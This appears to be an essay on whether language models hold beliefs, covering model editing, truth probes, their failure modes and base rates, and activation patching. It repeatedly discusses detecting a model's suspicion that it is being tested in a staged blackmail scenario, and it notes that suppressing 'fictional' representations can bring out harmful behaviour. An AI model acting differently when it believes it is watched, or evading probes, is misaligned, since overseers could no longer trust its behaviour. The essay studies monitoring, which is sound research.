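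Ramsey and colleagues add that a network has only one pattern of activation at a time, whereas people have many beliefs at once. However, a single pattern can vary along many directions at once, and researchers can change it along one direction without changing the others. If different directions carry different contents, the pattern contains the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument.

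### Core and total realisers

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's 1981 distinction between core and total realisers helps to specify how much of a system a belief occupies. Suppose that activity in certain nerve fibres plays the role of pain in people. Activity in the same fibres in a dish would not be pain, because it plays that role only when the fibres are connected to the rest of a nervous system. Shoemaker called the activity in the fibres the core realiser of the pain. The total realiser is that activity together with everything else it needs to play the role.

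If C is the core realiser and B is the background it needs, then

C and B together are sufficient for the belief,

but C alone is not. Two beliefs can have different core realisers and share almost all of their background. In the network with two weights, the total realiser of each answer includes both weights and the rule for combining them. The core realiser of the belief about the train is the part of the weights that varies with b, which is how far they lie along the direction (1, −1). It is a direction in the space of weights instead of activations.

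Ramsey and colleagues observe that every answer depends on much of the network. This is therefore true of total realisers, and it would also be true of brains. But their conclusion requires the stronger claim that there are no separate core realisers.

Interpretability findings at best locate core realisers. A probe finds something in the activations that varies with a label, and an intervention finds something that affects the output. Neither identifies the background, which for a language model includes most of the weights and often other activations in the same run. In the earlier toy network with inputs p and s, the hidden value h was the core realiser and s was part of the background.

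The claim that an activation realised Claude's suspicion is most plausible if it is about a core realiser, so the same activation need not be a suspicion in another model.

### Editing one standing belief

If standing beliefs have separate core realisers in the weights, it should be possible to change one belief and leave the others alone. The edit mentioned earlier, which made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, was an attempt to do this using ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues developed in 2022. The results from that period are dated, but they show most clearly what a test for separate realisers involves.

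To locate a fact in the model, the researchers added noise to its representation of the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored activations from a normal run, a few at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the name worked especially well. They concluded that weights in those layers are used to retrieve facts about whatever the name refers to.

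They treated a matrix of weights W there as a memory that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value Wk, which carries information about it. To replace the value for the Eiffel Tower's key k* with a new value v*, ROME changes the matrix so that any key k now produces

W′k = Wk + (d · k)(v* − Wk*)

Of the vectors d that satisfy d · k* = 1, the method uses the one that makes d · k as small as possible, on average, for ordinary text. The Eiffel Tower's key therefore gets exactly the new value, and most other keys get almost the value they had before. As in the two-weight network, but on a larger scale, the change may alter every number in the matrix while mainly affecting one subject.

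For simple completions, then, something like functional discreteness seems to hold. But the edit to GPT-J failed when the prompt started from Rome instead of the tower. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues tested several editing methods on questions that require more than one step. If an edit gives a country a new head of government, for example, the model should also change its answer when asked who the head of government's spouse is. The edited models could usually repeat the new fact, but they did very badly on such questions.

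Hase and colleagues raised a different problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found almost no relation between where tracing located a fact and where editing it worked best. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. This makes sense if an edit can override the old record without changing it, in which case a successful edit is no evidence of where the fact was stored. In Shoemaker's terms, an edit adds a core realiser for a new belief, possibly somewhere else, and the core realiser of the old one may still be there.

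Later results support this reading. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tests how deeply models believe implanted facts by asking questions several steps removed from the fact and by challenging the model directly. Editing particular weights worked poorly. Training the model on many invented documents that treated the fact as true often worked much better, though implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. So the method that could change weights throughout the model produced something more like a belief.

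Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what individual neurons add to a model's output. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the topic is a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The two beliefs share this neuron, so it is the combination of neurons that is specific to each belief.

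They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when it is moved to most other layers. This may partly explain why edits work in unexpected places.

Removing a belief seems harder than adding one. Developers sometimes train models to "unlearn" dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that stops giving an answer may therefore still have the belief, just as Henry may still have his when he fails to think of the refrigerator.

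These results favour Egan's view, against Ramsey and colleagues, that beliefs can be separate causes even when their storage is distributed. They give less support to the idea that each standing belief is found in one place. A model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris looks more like several associations, and a single edit rarely changes them all.

### Recalling that bananas are yellow and checking it

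Different uses of a fact might also depend on different mechanisms. In Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered yes, and when they replaced "yellow" with "red" it answered no.

Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the process they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question. Instead, certain attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another, seemed to do the checking. Some of these, which they call concordance heads, respond when the colour and the fruit go together, and others, the discordance heads, respond when they don't. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red"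 in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model worked out the total first.

The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports the stronger conclusion that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected mechanism to confirm the statement "Bananas are yellow." In the article, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another, since nobody asks what a book really thinks.

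In the published experiment, Kamath and colleagues traced how the model checks a colour suggested in the question, not how it names a banana's colour when nobody has suggested one. The checking heads also respond to the model's general representations of bananas and of yellow, which other mechanisms can use too. Kamath and colleagues call their account of the heads preliminary. The experiment is good evidence that checking doesn't have to include recalling, but not that the two draw on entirely separate information.

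People show a similar split. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo point out that anyone can confirm that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" when asked for one. We might say that such a person has the information for one purpose and not for another, but few of us would say that they have two unconnected minds.

Philosophers call a person's beliefs fragmented when different parts of the belief system, which may contradict each other, guide the person on different occasions. Lewis reported that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs from this set on different occasions, but never all three together.

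Fragmentation does not rule out local states, because each fragment could have its own core realiser, and a researcher could locate one of them. But it would be a mistake to call that state the belief that bananas are yellow without qualification, since it might only be what lets the model approve the sentence "Bananas are yellow". The mistake would matter little if the model's answers to questions always agreed with its judgements of sentences. If the model would say "yellow" when asked for the colour but reject the sentence, a researcher who had found only the mechanism for checking sentences would be wrong about what the model would tell people.

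### Representations with many uses

The case for separate mechanisms has to be weighed against evidence that models also use one representation for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that a model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, their method finds the direction that, averaged over a thousand texts, does most to make the model say that word now or later. At layer l it begins with the average

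Jₗ = E[∂h_final / ∂hₗ]

which measures how a small change in the activations at layer l affects the last layer at the same position and at later ones. The directions for the individual words follow from Jₗ and the weights that turn the last layer into words.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers took a text about France, measured how far the activation lay along the "France" and "China" directions, and exchanged the two amounts without changing the rest of the activation. The same swap made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give the capital, language and continent of China in answer to three different questions about France. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected new answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, possibly because the model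 represents small numbers in some other way.

This is evidence of a separable state that several processes read, but not yet of a separable belief, because "France" is a concept and not a proposition. The swap changed which country the model was answering about, and presumably didn't change whatever it believed about France.

Another of their experiments comes closer. They gave the model a passage in Spanish that never mentioned the language, and replaced its internal state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a question about the passage. The model then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its answers about how to say hello and about the currency before the euro changed in the same way. A single state apparently influenced all these answers, much as one belief would. The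 swap is naturally described as replacing the model's judgment that the passage was in Spanish.

But when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence when they inserted one. Information about the language was evidently available elsewhere, and these two tasks did not depend on the state they had changed. Over eight passages, the model's answers about the language changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected.

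Sometimes the shared representation appears only when a task requires it. While the model continued a text with lines of a certain length, the word directions showed no sign of a character count. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in those directions, and swapping them changed its answer. The same swap didn't change where the model broke its lines.

These findings are compatible with the bananas case. Gurnee and colleagues found shared representations in what a model can report and reason with. They also found processing that bypasses those representations, and checking a familiar fact could be processing of that kind, although nobody seems to have tested this. Their method covers only concepts that a single vocabulary item names, and they think it captures the shared representations incompletely. But if a model does use a judgment for both reporting and reasoning,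 that judgment is a better candidate for having its own core realiser than a fact the model has learned and isn't using.

A suspicion of being tested might well be such a judgment. Gurnee and colleagues report that words like "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in these representations during safety tests, and that removing them could bring out harmful behaviour. A model can have "fictional" active without having judged that it is in a test, so this is stronger evidence that a separable state exists than that any particular name for it is correct.

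### Belief as a property of the whole system

After the swap, the model identified the passage as French and reasoned as if it were, but continued it in Spanish. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would deny that whether the model believed the passage was in French needs a yes-or-no answer. On his account, believing something means having most of the dispositions we associate with believing it, including dispositions to speak, act, reason and feel in certain ways. Someone who has only some of them is in between believing and not believing.

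Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student makes a clever remark. He thinks it would be misleading to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. Ramsey and colleagues, by contrast, say of a related case that a person can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still look for them in the bedroom, because the belief is there but idle. For Schwitzgebel, whether someone has a belief depends on what they are disposed to do, think and feel, and no separate stored item would settle it.

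Daniel Dennett also locates belief in the whole system. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that beliefs are patterns in what a system does, which we can see when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. Dennett considers a pattern real if describing it is more efficient than listing every detail. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in physics although they are not parts of objects. A ring's centre of gravity, for example, is in the hole.

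If either of them is right, Ramsey and colleagues' argument fails at a different point. A network without discrete states could still have beliefs, because having them would depend on what the network does or would do. Egan defends common sense without going this far. She still holds that beliefs are internal causes of behaviour, and denies only that common sense includes any claim about how they are realised.

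The drawback of Dennett's and Schwitzgebel's view is that an activation can't strictly be a belief. It can at most explain some of the dispositions that make up the belief, just as a lump of lead inside a toy can explain where the toy's centre of gravity is without being the centre of gravity. Moving the lead moves the centre of gravity, and swapping "Spanish" for "French" similarly changed several of the model's dispositions together. That result holds however we define belief.

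Cases like Clouseau's are a difficulty for the view. If his beliefs about the hotel and about the train both dispose him to conclude that the butler is lying, a list of his dispositions may not show which belief he used. Someone who thinks there is a fact about this needs to appeal to internal causes as well as dispositions. That gives researchers a reason to look inside a model, though it doesn't make the beliefs themselves internal states.

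How closely one activation can be tied to Claude's suspicion of a test in the blackmail run depends on how much that activation explains. Suspecting a test would involve many dispositions, such as admitting the suspicion if asked, discounting the engineer's distress, and expecting nobody to read the threatening email. If changing one activation altered all of these, a follower of Schwitzgebel could accept that activation as the core of what made it true that Claude suspected a test. If the change altered only Claude's answer when asked whether it was in a test, the activation would account for one disposition, which on Schwitzgebel's view would be too little for Claude to count as believing that it was.

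## What probes can establish

Researchers need a reason to single out one activation before they test how much it explains, and they usually get that reason from a probe. Several groups also hope to use probes to detect lies, by comparing a model's output with what the model seems to represent as true.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents statements about cities as true or false. They can build a linear probe in four steps:

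1. They collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (labelled 1) and "Rome is the name of a country" (labelled 0).
2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activation h at one layer. They normally use the last token, because the model has not processed the whole statement before then.
3. They look for a list of numbers w and a single number b that make the score w · h + b positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
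4. They check the scores of statements that they did not use in step 3.

For step 3 they often use logistic regression, which converts the score z into a number between 0 and 1,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and adjusts w and b to bring these numbers as close as possible to the labels. Imagine an activation with only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The list w picks out a direction in the activations, and b determines how far along it the verdict changes from false to true.

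The fourth step matters because a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights to adjust, one for each number in an activation. Given 1,600 training statements, it could almost certainly match any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Only success on new statements is evidence that the labels correspond to something in the model.

Researchers can also check that the information comes from the model's training and not from the probe. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 by chance. The four probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights.

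A probe's classification of a single activation always depends on other activations. For any activation that isn't all zeros, some choices of w and b classify it as "true" and others as "false". The justification for a particular choice is how well it sorts the labelled examples. Saying that this activation represents the aether statement as false therefore means that it lies on the same side of the probe's boundary as the model's activations for other false statements. If the labelled examples have little in common with the aether statement, they provide little support for the classification.

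The output of 0.82 is also not the model's own degree of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he invests according to his own predictions. Likewise, an accurate probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model draws the same conclusion from it.

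### The first truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They used Meta's OPT 6.7b, now a very old model. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. Their accuracy was fairly impressive.

Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe's outputs for the two are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the average of

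(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probe's outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as probabilities should. The second is small when one of the outputs is close to 0, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues reported that the probes were often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers to the same questions. On GPT-J, the only model they tested with the design that modern chatbots use, accuracy was 62.1%.

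Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their labelled probes were 69% to 83% accurate on topics that did not overlap with the training topics. But on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes for scientific facts were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Even when the training set included the original facts and negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts reached only 60%.

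The probes trained without labels satisfied the formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. These add up to nearly 1, and one is close to 0, so the probe had met both requirements by detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adjusting the activations to hide the grammar, but that adjustment did not work here.

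### Truth and polarity

Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark argued that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction. In one method, they computed this direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Directions found with one set of statements often separated true from false statements in other sets. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probes in the role-playing study on Marks and Tegmark's statements.

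Bürger and colleagues explained in 2024 why a direction of this kind could fail on negations. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarises the finding, a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes general truth with something that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. A simplified version of their model is

h = m + τg + τsq

Here m is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction vectors g and q span a two-dimensional subspace.

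For affirmative statements, the part that varies with truth is τ(g + q), so a probe trained on them alone will tend to learn the direction g + q. For negated statements, that part is τ(g − q). If g and q are at right angles, the probe's score for a negated statement varies with

(g + q) · τ(g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

If q is longer than g, the probe's score is negative for true negated statements and positive for false ones, so the probe classifies negated statements backwards. That would explain accuracies below 50%. Adding negated statements to the training set lets researchers separate g from q.

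The product τs is +1 whenever the statement, with any "not" removed, is true. So q tracks whether the earth orbits the sun, and g tracks whether the sentence about it is true. In the toy network, too, h stood for a fact only in combination with s.

Whether g exists depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics, in eight versions of Llama. The probes failed on every topic for both versions of Llama 2 7B. They worked on four topics for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six for the version trained to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues concluded that the inconsistency was in the weaker models themselves, noting that the kind of probe made little difference for more capable models.

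They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, but a probe at 0.55 would be almost useless for judging a single statement. They also did not test the model that Levinstein and Herrmann had used. Still, evidently not every language model has a consistent truth direction, and a probe that works on one model is weak evidence about another. Failure on Llama 2 7B also doesn't show that the model had no beliefs about animals, since it might have represented truth differently in affirmative and negated sentences.

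Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a possible explanation of why a model that learns to predict text would represent truth in this way. They trained a one-layer model on text where true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. This helped it predict the text because a false statement was a sign that the next one would be false too. They found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. If truth directions arise like this, they may partly track how reliable the current text is, and would probably be sensitive to context.

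### Ruling out likelihood and other rivals

Researchers can label statements about settled questions, but the true ones also have other properties that a probe might detect, such as being commonly believed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that high accuracy on more questions of the same sort can't show whether the probe detects truth or one of these other properties. Researchers need statements that separate them, such as true statements that few people believe.

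The most obvious alternative is that a probe detects likelihood rather than truth. A model trained on mostly accurate text, and then trained to be honest, usually assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one, so a probe could succeed by detecting how likely the words are. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model first reads several questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. The model then assigns a higher probability to a false answer, so a probe that tracks likelihood will score the false answer above the true one, unlike a probe that tracks truth.

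Two more tests use the same principle. In one, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not instructed to express it. In the other, the instructions ask for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The test compares "(13)", which is correct but in round brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in square brackets. A probe that tracks obedience will prefer "[11]".

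Their main data were 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the same models playing one of fifteen characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could then succeed by noticing which prompt mentioned a character. So they also placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. Four of the ten probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B had these AUROC scores:

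| Probe trained on | Answers after their own prompts | All answers after the character's prompt | Likelihood test | Private belief test | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
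| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are versions of the probes that Marks, Tegmark, Bürger and colleagues used. They pass the likelihood test, which supports the claim that they track something more than expectedness. But a score of 0.070 on the obedience test means the probe ranked the wrong answer above the right one almost every time.

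Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, shown in the last row, on data that included yes-or-no questions with an order to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer differed from the obedient one. They say its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because they chose the training data to remove those confusions. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, since the characters did not appear in training. However, on another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests and still scored only 0.171 when every answer followed the character's prompt. Controls rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers have thought of, and something else, which nobody has identified, must have misled this probe.

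Von Klinski and colleagues also had to decide what the model believes before they could tell whether a probe was right. They took its belief to be what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. To identify this, they sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. This is sensible, but it means that a probe counts as right when it agrees with a belief they had already ascribed from behaviour. A probe can extend such ascriptions to new cases, but the first ones still depend on the researchers' judgment.

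### Whether the readings behave like beliefs

A truth representation is more like a belief if it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four with linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. The directions were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on varied data, so uniformity depended partly on the training method. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support ascribing attitudes to models on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state's role makes it a belief. But coherence was only moderate, which is a reason for caution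 about any one reading, because incoherent readings can't all be correct beliefs and may not all be beliefs.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared their truth probes with behaviour. For each of fifteen historical characters, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 that the character would have rejected. They then tested whether a model that appeared to have made a statement of the first kind would stand by it. In one test they asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement.

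The table shows three ways of training Llama 3.3 70B. Probe scores again run from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one.

| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer training in the character's outlook | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad advice that made the model broadly harmful | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

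The harmful model was tested on different false claims, many about historical atrocities, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others. The clearest result is in the first row, where the model adopted the character's identity in 98.4% of answers to questions about details such as its name and birthplace. It rarely defended the character's false beliefs, and its probe scores hardly changed, as one would expect of a model that was acting a part. The second row shows a limit of the probe. That model defended its claims slightly more often than the harmful model did, but its score changed less than half as much.

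Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether scores predicted behaviour on individual statements. Among the role-playing models, the rate of defending a statement rose from about 7% for scores one standard deviation below average to 27% for scores one standard deviation above. The correlation of 0.21 is too large to be chance over this many statements, but much too weak to predict what a model will do with any particular one. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly reports that models tended not to retract a wrong answer when internal indicators suggested that they believed it.

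Other evidence makes the role-playing result look less general. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed prepared conversations to a version of Gemma, including one where the model ends up describing itself as a god. Probe readings stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, with factual answers now towards the "non-factual" end of the direction. The two results may differ because a whole conversation changes a model more than a prompt that tells it to be Darwin, or because the studies used different models and probes.

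Such a reversal may mean that the model changed its belief about the topic, as the probe indicates. It may also mean that the probe is wrong because the direction has come to represent something else, such as what fits the story. The probe gives the same reading in both cases, but tests like those of Sturgeon and colleagues could help tell them apart, because a model that was only following the story should drop the claim when someone asks a serious question that depends on it.

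A belief should also remain stable given whatever else the believer thinks. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile than its belief about Paris, but a probe that looks at each statement separately would not reveal this.

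They used a probe with three answers, true, false and neither, and trained it partly on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." If X is the set of statements other than P that the probe does not classify as false, the stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x in X with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X)

where t is the lowest score among the statements that the probe classifies as believed. To estimate Pr(P | x), they applied a probe to the sentence "Given x, P."

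The study tested twelve models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines, and the meanings of words. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines, and 0.74 for words. The score of a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

More importantly, Dies and colleagues tested whether stability predicted behaviour. They paired statements that had similar probe scores but different stability, asked the model to judge each one, and then challenged its answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its answer changed more, on average, for the less stable statements. The effects were small. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero, and one was entirely below. The changes also included increases in confidence, so they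 don't simply measure how much the model gave in.

Most of the added statements had no bearing on P. Surat's location should not depend on Tripoli's, so some of the instability may come from the extra clause disturbing the probe rather than from any relation between the model's beliefs. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that features of the statements or of the measurement could explain why the same statements were fragile across different models. Even so, the study gives some reason to think that two activations with the same score can differ in how belief-like they are.

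### Reading off whole propositions

A truth probe labels a supplied sentence true or false. Feng and colleagues' probes for names, countries and the links between them recover the proposition itself. If a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Carol lives in France, a program matches each name with the country most strongly linked to it and writes out propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

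The program writes that sentence, so the sentence doesn't show whether the model itself ever connects Greg with Italy. Similarly, if each coat in a cloakroom has a numbered label and each guest has a matching ticket, anyone who sees both can work out whose coat is whose. But the attendant may not use the numbers, since he might recognise the guests.

How the method generalises is some evidence that the model itself combines names and countries into propositions. With 20 names and 20 countries there are 400 possible propositions, but the method needs to detect only 40 words and one kind of link. If it works for pairs that researchers did not use to build it, the model must mark links between names and countries in a regular way, because the method contains no information about who lives where. Researchers need interventions to test whether anything later in the model uses those marks.

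The issue is more serious when the decoder does more computation. For example, the successful probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT may have computed a colour that the network never computes. Some researchers prefer linear probes partly because a simple decoder can compute less on its own.

If the model does compose the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, the internal state that represents it may be spread over several positions in the text, with one activation for Greg, another for Italy, and something that links them. None of these alone would have the content of the whole proposition. Even a probe that decoded the proposition perfectly would not establish whether the model believed it or had only recorded what was in the text about Greg.

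### From many states to one

Suppose researchers have a probe for suspicion of being tested, and that it has passed every control. When the model suspects a test, the probe gives a positive reading 95% of the time (its sensitivity). When the model does not, it gives a negative reading 95% of the time (its specificity). Suppose also that the model suspects a test in 1% of its states. For 10,000 states, the expected numbers are:

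| | Positive reading | Negative reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Does not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 positive readings, 95 are correct. In symbols,

P(suspects | positive) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

So only about 16% of the probe's positive readings are correct, although it classifies 95% of states correctly. More than 99.9% of its negative readings are correct. Researchers who tested the probe on equal numbers of suspicious and unsuspicious states would have found 95% of its positive readings correct, and might have expected the same in use.

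The calculation assumes that each state either is or isn't a case of suspicion, and that the researchers labelled their test cases correctly. Borderline cases, like those Schwitzgebel describes, would make the error rates unclear.

It also assumes that the error rates carry over from the test cases to the new state, but they may not, even when the direction does. Sturgeon and colleagues found that putting statements into chat format shifted their probe scores. A constant shift preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC doesn't change, but it can move many scores across the threshold. It was safe to compare groups of statements, as they did, but it is much less safe to classify a single statement by its score. At some middle layers of Llama, their probe for plain text did no better than chance in chat format.

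The 1% base rate is also an assumption, and it is probably much too low for a run like the one where Claude declined to blackmail the engineer. Researchers staged that scenario, and the model sometimes wrote that it suspected this. If the model suspects a test in a quarter of comparable states, a positive reading is right 86% of the time. The activation and the reading are the same in both calculations, but researchers are comparing this state to a different group of states. There may be no single correct group, because the run belongs to the set of all Claude's conversations, the set of staged scenarios, and the set of staged scenarios where the model behaved well.

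Finally, the calculation assumes that the researchers have no evidence beyond one positive reading. A second positive reading from an independent method with the same error rates would raise the 16% to 78%. But two probes trained on the same examples are likely to make the same mistakes, and so are readings from neighbouring words. Taking many readings can also increase the chance of a false alarm. If a probe with a 5% false alarm rate examined 50 positions in a transcript, and its errors were independent, it would give at least one false alarm in 92% of transcripts where the model suspected nothing. The tool that translated Claude's activations must have a much lower false alarm rate, since its translations mentioned a test in less than 1% of ordinary transcripts when Anthropic sampled 50 positions in each. But the rate could be higher in staged blackmail scenarios, which are unlike ordinary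 transcripts.

The 16% measures how strongly the reading supports the claim about this state. It doesn't mean that the state is 16% of a suspicion or that the model is 16% sure. The claim about the state is true or false whatever the probe's record elsewhere, but researchers who rely on the probe have to argue roughly as follows:

1. In this model, on inputs like these, states with a positive reading are usually suspicions of a test.
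2. This state has a positive reading.
3. So this state is probably a suspicion of a test.

The first premise is a local regularity that can be true despite exceptions. The argument is therefore defeasible, meaning that further information can undermine the conclusion even if both premises are true. Some information is direct evidence that the model did not suspect a test, for instance that it went on to do everything it could to protect the engineer. Other information shows only that the run was unlike those on which researchers tested the probe, perhaps because the prompt told the model to play a character. In that case the model may well have suspected a test, but the probe's reading is no longer a good reason to think so.

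## What interventions on a single run can establish

Researchers can trust a probe's classification of one activation only as far as the probe has been accurate on others. An intervention seems to avoid this dependence on other cases. If changing one state in a single run changes what the model does, researchers have apparently learned what that state did in that run, without relying on any regularity.

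### Activation patching

The most common intervention of this kind is activation patching, where researchers copy an activation from one run into another. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used it in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave models short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt then asks what one of them believes a container holds, and tells the model to answer "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. One of their patches worked as follows:

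1. They ran the model on an original prompt. The story was about David and Carla, but the question was what Bob believes the bottle contains, so the model answered "unknown".
2. They ran it on a second prompt, where Bob took David's place in the story, and recorded the activations. The model answered "beer".
3. They ran the original prompt again, but at one layer they replaced the activation for David's name with the one they had recorded for Bob's.
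4. They let the model compute everything after that point as usual and checked whether its answer had changed to "beer".

If replacing an activation changes the model's answer, that activation made a difference to the answer. By repeating the replacement at every layer and for different words, the researchers could trace where the relevant information was at each stage. Information about the drink, for instance, stayed at the word "beer" through the earlier layers and then moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

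### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching a whole activation can show where something important is, but not what it is. To learn what it is, researchers often compare the network with a simple algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens a modern network to the weather or an economy, which also have many small variables that affect one another in complicated ways, yet a meteorologist can still talk usefully about a storm. Similarly, an algorithm with a few variables is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

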